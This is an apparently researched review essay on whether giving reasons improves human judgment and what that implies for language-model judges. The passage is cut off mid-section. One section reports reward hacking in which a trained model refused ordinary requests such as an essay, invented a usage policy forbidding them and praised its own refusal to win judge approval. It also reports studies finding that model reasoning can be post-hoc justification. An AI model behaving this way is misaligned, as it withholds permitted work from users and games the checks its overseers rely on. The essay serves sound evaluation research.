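# Whether giving reasons improves human judgment, and what that implies for language models used as judges

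## What it means for reasons to improve a judgment

A model judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. Developers use model judges to compare chatbots, filter text and supply feedback during training, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that human experts would need 100 days and about $82,000 to make the 19,500 judgments in its test of a judge. A cheap commercial model makes them in under an hour for less than $7.

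Anyone who sets up a model judge has to decide whether it should give its verdict (its final score or choice) immediately or write out its reasons first. A thinking judge writes a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in text, before giving its verdict, while an answer-only judge gives only the verdict. People use thinking judges in the hope that written reasons will make grades more accurate and less biased. Psychologists have tested much the same idea on people for decades, with mixed results.

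Practice with models is divided too. In the sample grading prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, the model writes a step-by-step analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 10. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) changed an existing prompt of this kind to put the score first and found closer agreement with human annotators. The change also shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 10. However, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models were about ten percentage points more accurate when they reasoned first. The models and tasks differed, so both findings may well be right, but neither order is a safe default.

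The two main grading formats are pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one answer on a scale, and pairwise comparison, in which it chooses the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, treats them as one function that takes either one or two answers as input, which hides how much their results can differ. When Feng and colleagues checked whether each judge's scores matched its pairwise choices, the best of thirteen models reached 78% agreement on an easy set of answers and 42% on a hard one.

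### When verdicts train another model

A wrong verdict does limited damage if the judge is only ranking models, but more if the judge is a reward model, whose verdicts are used to train another model. Over many thousands of graded answers, training pushes that model towards whatever the judge scores highly, so if the judge overrates some feature, the model will produce more and more of it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train other models, which the gold standard graded. With answer-only judges, most of the trained models reached the top score from the judge that had trained them, while their scores from the gold standard first rose and then fell, which researchers call reward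 hacking.

With thinking judges, the gold standard's scores also rose, but the answers show that this was not a success. One model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it replied that the platform did not allow essays. A different judge, GPT-4.1, also preferred these answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on creative writing tasks.

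Ordinary checks on the judges gave little warning of this. An answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a thinking judge with 4 billion did (0.88 against 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the models trained with the answer-only judge were the ones whose gold-standard scores fell.

### Three things called giving reasons

The phrase "giving reasons" covers three different activities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

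In experiments, the instruction to list reasons before judging is called reasons analysis. For example, someone tastes a jam, writes down why they like or dislike it, and then rates it. Because the reasons come before the rating, they can change it, though not necessarily for the better. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than students who did not.

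People may also give reasons after they have made a judgment. These reasons come too late to affect it, so what matters is whether they are true. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. People sometimes don't notice that something influenced them. A sincere and sensible explanation can therefore be wrong about what caused the judgment.

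Finally, a person may make a judgment knowing that they will have to explain it. Psychologists call this accountability, which Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, define as pressure to justify one's views to others. Timing matters a good deal. People who learn that they must explain themselves before they see the evidence, and who do not know what their audience thinks, often look for objections in advance. Expecting to explain a judgment affects it even if nobody ever asks for the explanation, and can strengthen some biases as well as reduce others.

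A chain of thought appears to be reasons analysis. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so reasons written before a verdict are part of the input that produces it. It is much less clear that those reasons always affect the verdict. They may instead function like an after-the-fact explanation, even though they are written first.

Several experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning can justify a decision it has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would call an external tool. The probe sometimes predicted this correctly before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the opposite decision, the model switched its decision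 in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and its written reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for final answers. Models steered towards a wrong answer sometimes wrote false premises to support it, or gave the answer even though it did not follow from the premises they wrote.

Written reasoning may contribute to a model's answer, at least on harder questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the easier set, which mostly calls for recall, probes of the model's internal state could identify its final answer long before the text revealed it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the internal answer and the written argument developed more closely together. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident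 saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and up to 30% on the hard ones, at similar accuracy. The contrast between the two sets was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but much less clear for GPT-OSS, the other large model.

None of these three experiments tested grading, which presumably includes both kinds of task. Finding the faulty step in a long proof takes work that a model can do in writing, but preferring one poem to another may not.

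Some direct evidence on judges comes from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which tested five small open models on pairs of summaries with true, swapped or meaningless labels. The explanations changed with the labels even where the verdict stayed the same. Almost any change to a prompt will alter the wording of the reply, so it is more telling that for two of the five judges the explanations moved towards the language of the label. The study also illustrates how easily different kinds of reason-giving are confused in practice. Tapwal and colleagues describe one protocol as reasoning through set criteria before deciding, but the prompt they print for it puts the verdict before the explanation.

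### Four measures of improvement

The most obvious measure of improvement is agreement with a criterion, an outside standard such as a known correct answer, the verdict of an expert panel or the choices of ordinary annotators. A sum has an indisputable answer, but the criterion for an essay is usually what some people preferred, and people differ. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% among annotators in two well-known datasets. In their own study, graduate-level annotators gave incompatible verdicts on about a third of difficult pairs when the order of the answers changed. Different people judged the two orders, so the figure mixes personal disagreement with the effect of order. A judge that disagrees with a criterion like this is not always wrong.

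Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, their length, or a famous name attached to one of them. Anchoring is a bias in which a number seen just before making an estimate pulls the estimate toward it. It recurs in research on both people and models. In the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

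Model judges show a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a note to the grading prompt giving a randomly chosen low score that appeared to come from an earlier round. Seven of eight judges then marked the same texts lower, by up to 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The note also described the text as a revision and numbered the attempt, so the score may not account for the whole drop. A chain of thought did not reduce the effect on the one combination of model and task where the team tried it.

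Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant, most often the order of the answers. It is practical to measure because it needs no criterion. But a judge can easily be consistent for bad reasons. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent when the order changed.

The fourth measure is calibration of confidence. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Calibration and accuracy can vary independently, and Tetlock and Boettger list them as separate effects in earlier work on accountability. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains why the probability of the verdict token is a poor measure of confidence for a model judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning has already committed the model to a verdict, and the token merely copies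 it. A probability near 1 therefore reveals little about how close the decision was.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Three judges compare 100 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer is better. Every judge sees every pair twice, once with the better answer first and once with it second, so each judge gives 200 verdicts.

The answer-only judge is right about 60 pairs in both orders and wrong about 20 in both orders. In the other 20 pairs, it picks whichever answer comes first. When the same judge writes out its reasons before each verdict, it gets ten of the pairs it used to get wrong right, but it still picks the first answer in the 20 pairs where its verdict depends on order. The third judge favours neither position, but each of its verdicts has an independent 80% chance of being right.

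| | Answer-only judge | Same judge, with reasoning | Erratic judge (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better answer comes first | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct when the better answer comes second | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Verdicts for the answer in first place | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Consistency across the two orders | 80% | 80% | 68% |

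Reasoning has raised the judge's accuracy by ten points but has not changed its bias toward the answer in first place. The judge still picks that answer in 60% of its verdicts, when an unbiased judge would pick it in 50%. A tester who looked only at accuracy would call the judge improved and miss the bias.

The erratic judge has no order bias but the lowest consistency of the three. Its two verdicts on a pair match only if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they match on 68 pairs in 100. Low consistency therefore doesn't prove bias, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their order-swapping measure combines systematic position bias with randomness. One can distinguish the two by checking which position the inconsistent verdicts favor. The reasoning judge favors the answer in first place in all 20 of its inconsistent pairs, whereas the erratic judge's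 32 split about evenly between first and second.

Taking the majority of three verdicts in each order would raise the erratic judge's accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but it would not help a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### What a fair test needs

To show that giving reasons improves judgment, a tester needs the same judge to assess the same items with and without reasoning, and nothing else can differ. This is easier to arrange with models than with people. Someone who has listed their reasons for liking a jam can't then judge it as if they hadn't, so psychologists usually compare separate groups. A model can grade the same items both ways without either attempt affecting the other.

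Jayarao and colleagues come close to this standard. They used Qwen 3 models, whose reasoning mode the user can switch on or off, gave both modes the same prompt content, and showed each pair in both orders. The one remaining mismatch is in the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. With reasoning on, the temperature was slightly lower, which makes output less random, but the cut-off for unlikely tokens was looser, which makes it more random. These differences are unlikely to have produced the ten-point gain in accuracy. They matter more for the consistency results, because randomness directly affects consistency.

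The comparison by Liu and colleagues is further from a fair test of reasoning itself, because their thinking judges learned from the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, while their answer-only judges learned from the scores alone. When the team left out the written reasoning and trained thinking judges only by rewarding accurate scores, the models trained with those judges showed the same reward hacking as before. Writing out reasons was not enough to produce the thinking judges' advantage, which depended on having a stronger model's reasoning to imitate.

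## Jams, courses and posters: people who analysed their reasons

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can worsen a judgment comes from a strawberry jam tasting. Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste five brands and rate how much they liked each one. Before rating, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their major.

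The jams differed widely in quality. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who prepared a classroom version of the experiment, report that experts ranked them first, 11th, 24th, 32nd and about 45th. In the procedure they describe, the experimenter throws the written reasons away. A second experimenter, who does not know which students wrote reasons, then has everyone rate the jams anonymously on a nine-point scale. The students do not expect to defend their ratings, so the experiment does not test the effect of accountability.

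For each student, Wilson and Schooler calculated the correlation between the student's ratings and the experts' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.55 among students who had written about their major and 0.11 among students who had analysed their reasons, and the lower average did not differ reliably from zero. These figures come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

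Those averages are based on little data, since each student's correlation uses only five jams and each group had about 25 students. The gap between the groups is roughly two and a half times its standard error, by the usual formula for the sampling error of a correlation. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly twice the reported size.

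### Choosing courses

Wilson and Schooler's second study was larger and used a more realistic decision. They gave 243 students information about college courses and compared the students' choices with expert opinion. One group analysed why they liked or disliked each course. Another group, in the "rate-all" condition, rated how much each piece of information influenced their decision. A control group did neither.

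Listing reasons and rating everything both led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) summarise the study and add that rating everything worsened choices more than listing reasons did. Control students were also more likely to remember the important information and to preregister for the highly rated courses.

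Wilson and Schooler attribute the damage to a different cause in each group. Students who listed reasons shifted their attention to poor criteria and chose by those, so they could end up with a firm preference for the wrong course. Students who rated everything ended up with more moderate opinions, because almost every course has good and bad features, and considering all of them makes the courses harder to tell apart. A grading rubric that requires a mark for every feature of an answer looks more like rating everything than like freely listing reasons.

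Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, ran a modified version of the course study to find out what was going wrong. Students who reflected on their decision generally distinguished less well between important and unimportant information than control students. They also seemed to process less of the information, which suggests that reflecting interfered with working through the course descriptions. They admitted that they had not weighted the information as they should have. This admission counts against the charitable reading that they had sensibly adapted their strategy to the task.

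### Posters, and satisfaction three weeks later

Disagreeing with the experts about jam is not obviously a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore judged each choice by whether the person who made it was still happy with it some weeks later.

Their participants were 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Each saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two described why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21 answered questions about their major, their university and their career plans. The experimenter threw away the written reasons, and the students rated the posters in private.

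The experimenter then said that the study was over and that, as a surprise gift, each student could take home the poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while the student chose. The copies were rolled up in bins with the blank side showing, so the experimenter could not see afterwards which one the student had taken.

Control students rated the two paintings about 7 out of 9 on average and the humorous posters just under 4. Students who had analysed their reasons rated the paintings about 6 and the humorous posters about 5.5. Twenty of the 21 control students (95%) took a painting home, compared with 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons (64%).

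A different experimenter telephoned the students an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would accept for it. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with +0.26 for the controls. The result held when the analysis excluded eight students who had taken part the previous semester and were called much later than the rest.

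Wilson and colleagues could rule out two simpler explanations for the drop in satisfaction. The students who gave reasons had not come to like posters less in general, since they had rated the ones they took home at least as highly as the controls had rated theirs. Giving reasons had not made their preferences less distinct either, because the gap between each student's highest and lowest rating was about the same in both groups. The drop is also the opposite of the usual pattern in research on cognitive dissonance, in which people come to like a thing more once they have chosen it.

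It is less clear whether the reason-givers were less satisfied because the exercise had changed their choice. If that were the whole explanation, only reason-givers who took a humorous poster should have been less satisfied than the controls. The humorous-poster group was the least satisfied (−0.45), but the caller reached only six of them. Reason-givers who took a painting were also less satisfied than controls who took one (−0.10 against 0.23), and the statistical test found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of poster. Analysing reasons lowered later satisfaction in this sample, but 43 students are too few to establish whether it did so by changing the choice, and Wilson and colleagues say that their explanation needs more direct evidence.

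### How written reasons could change a preference

Their explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that sincere explanations can be wrong. Someone may like a Monet haystack without being able to say why. If an experimenter asks for reasons, the person writes down whatever comes to mind easily and sounds sensible, for instance that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. Those features now count for more in the person's judgment, and features that are hard to put into words count for less. The person adopts the less favourable attitude that the reasons imply, and chooses accordingly. Later, when nobody is asking for reasons, the person forgets the listed features and goes back to weighing things as before.

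Suppose someone judges jams by a weighted sum of flavour and texture, each scored out of ten. Jam A scores 9 for flavour and 3 for texture, and jam B scores 6 and 8. Ordinarily flavour has a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.2, so jam A is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. But texture (lumpy, runny, full of seeds) is easier to write about than flavour, so listing reasons shifts the weights to 0.4 for flavour and 0.6 for texture.

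| | Weight on flavour | Weight on texture | Jam A | Jam B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before listing reasons | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Just after listing reasons | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Some weeks later | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

The person tastes the same things throughout and only the weights change. The preference flips when the weight on flavour falls below 0.625. Someone who buys jam B while the reasons are fresh ends up with a jar they value at 6.4 instead of one they value at 7.8.

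The same arithmetic shows why rating everything has a different effect. Suppose the person also scores sweetness (7 for A, 5 for B) and colour (6 for A, 5 for B), and gives all four features equal weight. Jam A now averages 6.25 and jam B averages 6, so A's lead has shrunk from 1.4 points to 0.25, and a passing mood could reverse it.

The poster study offers some support for the early steps. Assistants sorted the written reasons and found that students gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92). For the paintings, the counts were closer (1.59 against 1.20). Since the controls clearly preferred the paintings, these reasons are unlikely to reflect what normally drives such preferences. About three quarters of the reasons concerned the poster's colours or other content, and only 22% mentioned a feeling or a memory. The attitude implied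 by a student's reasons correlated very closely with the ratings she then gave (0.93 on average).

There is less evidence for the later steps. Wilson and colleagues did not measure what the students thought of the posters before the exercise, so they inferred that attitudes had changed from the difference between the groups. They inferred from the telephone calls that the students had returned to their old weights.

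On this account, giving reasons does harm only when the unexplained judgment is good and the reasons that come to mind point away from it. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the true ones, so listing them should be harmless. Reasons that agree with the first impression also change nothing, even if they aren't what caused it. Wilson and colleagues expect examining reasons to help when the first impression is bad, as with racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking.

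The same conditions apply to a model judge. Writing reasons could make its verdicts worse in this way only if its immediate verdicts already weighed the features of an answer well and the features easiest to write about were the wrong ones to rely on.

Earlier experiments found that attending to one's feelings, without trying to explain them, did not disrupt attitudes the way listing reasons did. People who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once, so repeating the exercise does not seem to undo its effect.

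### What Newell and Shanks dispute

Newell and Shanks accept that focusing on reasons can change people's choices. But in the MIT Press Reader, they doubt that the jam tasters' judgments became worse, or that the experiment reveals anything about an unconscious mind.

They object to the criterion because agreeing less with other people is not the same as being wrong, and because very few experiments show that analysing reasons makes choices objectively worse. This seems right for jam, and Wilson and colleagues concede the point. The objection is weaker for the course study, where the expert opinion consisted of student evaluations, because what students thought of a course is a reasonable guide to whether another student will be glad to have taken it.

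Predictions of basketball games can be checked against a more objective criterion, the result of the game. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which people who thought about their reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college games than people who were told to go with their gut. This is one of the few cases of the kind that Newell and Shanks ask for. But part of the difference may come from the instruction to use intuition helping the comparison group, rather than from thinking about reasons hurting the other group.

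Newell and Shanks have two further objections to the jam study, both about procedure. The first is that students who have just written that they like a jam's fruitiness may feel they ought to rate it highly, to be consistent. Throwing the reasons away and collecting anonymous ratings removes the pressure to look consistent to others, but people may also want to feel consistent. That would explain why ratings follow reasons, but not why the reasons conflicted with the experts' judgments, and it doesn't easily explain why people were less satisfied with a poster weeks later.

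The other objection is that most of the students tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, so they had to describe the flavours from memory and may have relied on whatever was easy to recall. Newell and Shanks point to a footnote in the original paper about five students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five students are too few to support a conclusion.

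Other experiments suggest that delay is not the main problem. The students in the poster study had the posters in front of them as they wrote. The psychologist Nalini Ambady tested delay separately, in an experiment that Newell and Shanks themselves describe. She had already found that strangers' ratings of college teachers, based on ten-second clips, agreed closely with end-of-semester ratings by the teachers' own students. In the follow-up, one group rated each teacher straight away, one counted backwards in nines while watching, one spent a minute listing reasons after each clip, and one just waited for a minute. The group that listed reasons did much worse than the other three. Those three, including the group that only waited, were about equally accurate.

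### Do people know their own weights?

The remaining dispute is about whether people are aware of what causes their judgments, and it goes back to Nisbett and Wilson. In one demonstration, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had influenced them. This looks like a clear case of people misreporting the cause of a judgment.

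Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that the shoppers may have been right. People usually inspect such a row from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it seems worse. If the stockings are identical, the shopper will always choose the last pair. The shopper is judging quality, and position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, which wouldn't normally be seen as an unconscious bias towards Thursday.

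They also cite later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than outside observers could, which contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have no such advantage. Both points weaken the general thesis that people cannot see into their own minds. They weaken the explanation of the jam and poster results much less, because it requires only that the reasons people write down are a poor sample of what normally sways them, and does not depend on an unconscious mind.

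Researchers can estimate how much weight a person actually gives each piece of information by having them judge many cases and fitting a statistical model to the verdicts. When Slovic and colleagues did this in 1972 with 13 stockbrokers, the estimated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights the brokers said they used. But Harries and colleagues (2000) gave an easier test to family doctors who had made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months afterwards, the doctors looked at 12 bar charts of different people's weights and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

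Newell and Shanks take this as evidence that people have more insight than the older research suggested. That seems fair, but recognising one's weights on a chart is easier than stating them unaided, as people must when they list their reasons.

Two other experiments that Newell and Shanks review come close to testing whether thinking changes how much weight people give each feature. Newell and colleagues (2009) asked people how important each feature was, and most had chosen the option their own answers favoured, whether they had thought carefully, worked on a distracting task or decided at once. But the researchers asked only after the choice, so if careful thought had changed someone's weights, both the choice and the answers would have reflected the new weights, and the change would have gone undetected.

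Usher and colleagues (2011) first asked people how much weight they gave to different features, then built each person a set of options in which one was best by those weights. Almost 70% of the people who did a distracting task chose that option, against fewer than 30% of those who thought carefully. This fits the idea that deliberation can lead people away from their earlier weights. However, the study doesn't properly test the effect of analysing reasons, because it had no group that decided at once, and thinking carefully is not the same as writing down reasons.

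### Thinking hard and listing reasons

Popular accounts often cite the jam study as proof that people should think less, which confuses it with the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis's theory that the unconscious mind makes better complex decisions while the conscious mind is busy with something else. In an early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after careful thought. Many later attempts failed to reproduce this advantage, including one with almost 400 participants. These failures count against Dijksterhuis's theory but not against the jam result, since the people who thought carefully in such experiments did not usually write down reasons.

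Thorsteinson and Withrow did include a group that wrote down reasons. Their 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments, with each fact shown for four seconds. One group rated the apartments immediately, while the other three first spent four minutes thinking, listing reasons or doing a memory task. The four groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

This experiment found no harm from listing reasons, but it is only weak evidence against it. With fewer than 40 students per group, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The task was also poorly suited to testing the mechanism, because the apartments were described in written facts, which left nothing hard to put into words. The best apartment had nine good points and three bad ones, so a student could find it by counting. Jam, posters and ten-second clips of teachers all contain much that a list of reasons leaves out.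 A similar difficulty arises in verbal overshadowing, where describing a face makes it harder to recognise.

In a later chapter, *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, Jamin Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) distinguish preferences, such as which sports team one likes, from predictions, such as whether it will win its next game. They reject any general verdict for or against analysis. Quick, unanalysed responses are often good, but irrelevant information can bias them without the person noticing.

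Their chapter also cites work by Halberstadt and Catty on how analytic thought disrupts decisions that people make by familiarity. This suggests one way that giving reasons can make predictions worse. Someone who backs the team whose name sounds more familiar will often be right, because successful teams get more coverage. But "I've heard of them" looks like a weak reason on paper, so a person who has to write something will probably write about something else. This explanation also fits the view, which Newell and Shanks take from the economist Herbert Simon, that intuition is a form of recognition and works best in familiar situations.

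### People who know the subject

If reasons do harm by being a poor sample of what a person believes, they should do less harm to people whose beliefs all support the same attitude. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found this pattern in political attitudes. People who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, and the reasons they gave often conflicted with one another and with what they had thought before. Knowledgeable people gave consistent reasons and did not change their attitudes.

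Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the poster study by dividing the students according to how many art courses they had taken. Among those with few courses, analysing reasons lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among those with more courses, the average rating changed little for the paintings (6.25 to 6.50) and rose slightly for the humorous posters (4.17 to 4.97). Later satisfaction dropped sharply in the first group (0.21 to −0.54) and slightly in the second (0.14 to −0.02).

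The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. The first eight students did not answer the question about art courses, which left only 35 across four groups. Knowledge did not significantly change the effect of giving reasons on ratings (p = 0.10) or on satisfaction (p = 0.14). A more focused test comparing the less knowledgeable reason-givers with everyone else was significant for satisfaction. Knowledge made no detectable difference to which poster people took home. The finding is believable mainly because it agrees with the earlier one about politics.

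In these studies, knowledge only protects people from the harm of analysing their reasons. In medicine, where a diagnosis can be right or wrong, knowledge may determine whether deliberation helps at all. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Mamede and colleagues (2010) in which doctors diagnosed complex cases immediately, after a distraction, or after a structured procedure for considering the diagnosis. Structured deliberation raised experienced doctors' accuracy by 50% over immediate diagnosis, but novices who deliberated did worse than novices who answered immediately.

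## Tasks where thinking in words hurts people, tried on language models

Whether giving reasons helps also depends on what people are judging. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) compared two tasks. In one, people judged how much others would like certain advertisements. In the other, they estimated uncertain facts, such as the length of the Amazon River. Some participants only answered, while others also had to give reasons. Giving reasons made people less accurate about the advertisements and more accurate about the facts.

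The advertisement result resembles the jam study, but it is harder to dismiss as a disagreement with experts because McMackin and Slovic measured accuracy objectively. It also makes sense that giving reasons affected their two tasks differently. Someone estimating the length of the Amazon can think about the size of South America and correct a careless first guess. Someone predicting the appeal of an advertisement has no comparable method, and their own immediate liking for it is probably a decent guide to other people's.

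McMackin and Slovic call the advertisement task "intuitive" and the factual task "analytic". These labels are useful only if we can apply them before seeing the results. Otherwise, we could call any task intuitive after finding that reasoning made people worse at it. Research on memory for faces suggests a more specific criterion, which is whether the thing being judged is hard to put into words.

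### Describing a face

In the classic demonstration of verbal overshadowing, published in 1990, the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, some participants spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did something else. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs of men who fitted a similar description. Of those who had described him, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others.

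Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect. A meta-analysis in 2001 estimated it at about 12 percentage points, which may still be too high, because the published studies reported more statistically significant results than such small samples should produce. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore organised a much larger test, described in *Registered Replication Report*. Thirty-one laboratories followed a preregistered plan and repeated the experiment with the original video and photographs, with at least 50 people in each condition.

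The plan mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. Describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. After a laboratory noticed the error, 22 of the teams reran the experiment with the crossword first and the description immediately before the photographs, and the drop was 16 points. The organisers decided on the second round before they knew the results of the first.

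The effect is therefore real but smaller than originally reported, and it depends heavily on timing. In the second round, the description came both longer after the video and sooner before the photographs, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. A model's chain of thought comes immediately before its answer, as the description did in that round.

One explanation of verbal overshadowing is that people remember their own poor description instead of the face. The experiments in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* count against this. Describing the culprit made both children and adults worse at identifying him, but neither the amount nor the quality of what they wrote predicted whether they would succeed. The researchers conclude that describing a face makes people examine it feature by feature. People who had written a description also failed more often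 to pick out a culprit who was present, which suggests that describing may make people more cautious about picking anyone. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports fewer correct identifications after a description with new materials, so the effect isn't limited to the 1990 video.

The poster study pointed to a different mechanism, because the students' ratings closely followed the content of their reasons. Written reasons may mislead people through their content, or writing them may change how people examine what they are judging. Anyone testing why a model's reasoning hurts its answers has to consider both possibilities.

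### Stories, photographs and what is easy to say

Faces are an extreme case, but Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, found a related problem in a task much closer to grading. Students read pairs of short stories and rated how well they matched. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter feathers for his arrows, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In a good analogy, a small country sells computers to a hostile neighbour, which then promises not to attack. A superficial match keeps the bird and the hunter but changes the plot, and the hunter later uses the feathers on a bolt that kills the bird.

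Students who gave reasons rated the matches as sounder than control students did. Students who wrote down what they remembered of the first story also gave higher ratings, so rehearsing the material may be enough to make two stories seem more alike. But the students who gave reasons were also worse at distinguishing stories that shared a plot from stories that shared only surface details.

Sieck and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for the posters. People can easily write that both stories contain a bird and a hunter, but find it harder to explain that in both a gift turns an attacker into a friend. The stories were entirely in words, so people's reasons can miss what matters even when there is no picture or flavour to describe. This makes the result more relevant to model judges, which mostly grade text.

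Leisti and Häkkinen (2017) found in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* that explaining can also help with visual judgments. They asked students to choose between versions of a photograph that differed slightly in blur, graininess, colour or brightness. They measured how stable the students' preferences were by counting circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Explaining the choices gave no benefit while the task was completely new, but it helped the students learn and made their preferences more stable in the long run. The differences between the photographs were small but easy to name, unlike the differences between faces.

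Leisti and Häkkinen also use a scheme by Dijkstra and colleagues (2013), which separates being able to judge well from being able to explain how. Explaining should hurt people who judge well from experience but lack the concepts to say why. It should help those who know the theory but have had little practice, such as young doctors. It should make no difference to experts, who have both kinds of knowledge, or to complete novices, who have neither. The scheme would explain why analysing reasons did less harm to students who had taken more art courses.

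### Taking longer without giving reasons

Dijksterhuis's theory that distraction improves complex decisions assumes that such decisions exhaust the limited resources of conscious thought, as Scientific American explains. Besides the failed replications described earlier, the research has a problem with its comparison group.

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) describes an experiment by Payne and colleagues (2008) that added a group of people who decided at their own pace. The distracted group did no better than this group. Distraction had looked good in the earlier experiments only because they put the careful thinkers at a disadvantage by making them spend far longer than they normally would.

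Lawson and colleagues raise the same question about advice to think slowly. They gave 1,706 people classic problems in statistical reasoning and included a control group that chose its own pace. Rushing people clearly lowered their accuracy. Telling them to slow down helped slightly at most, and the evidence for that benefit was equivocal. People who knew a simple form of the rule a problem required were also more likely to solve it. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know the rule may use the extra time to apply the wrong one more carefully.

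Telling people to deliberate may not change how they reach a decision. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks. Four experts rated each stock as good or bad, and participants could see how often each expert had been right. Half the participants were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and half to take their time and reflect.

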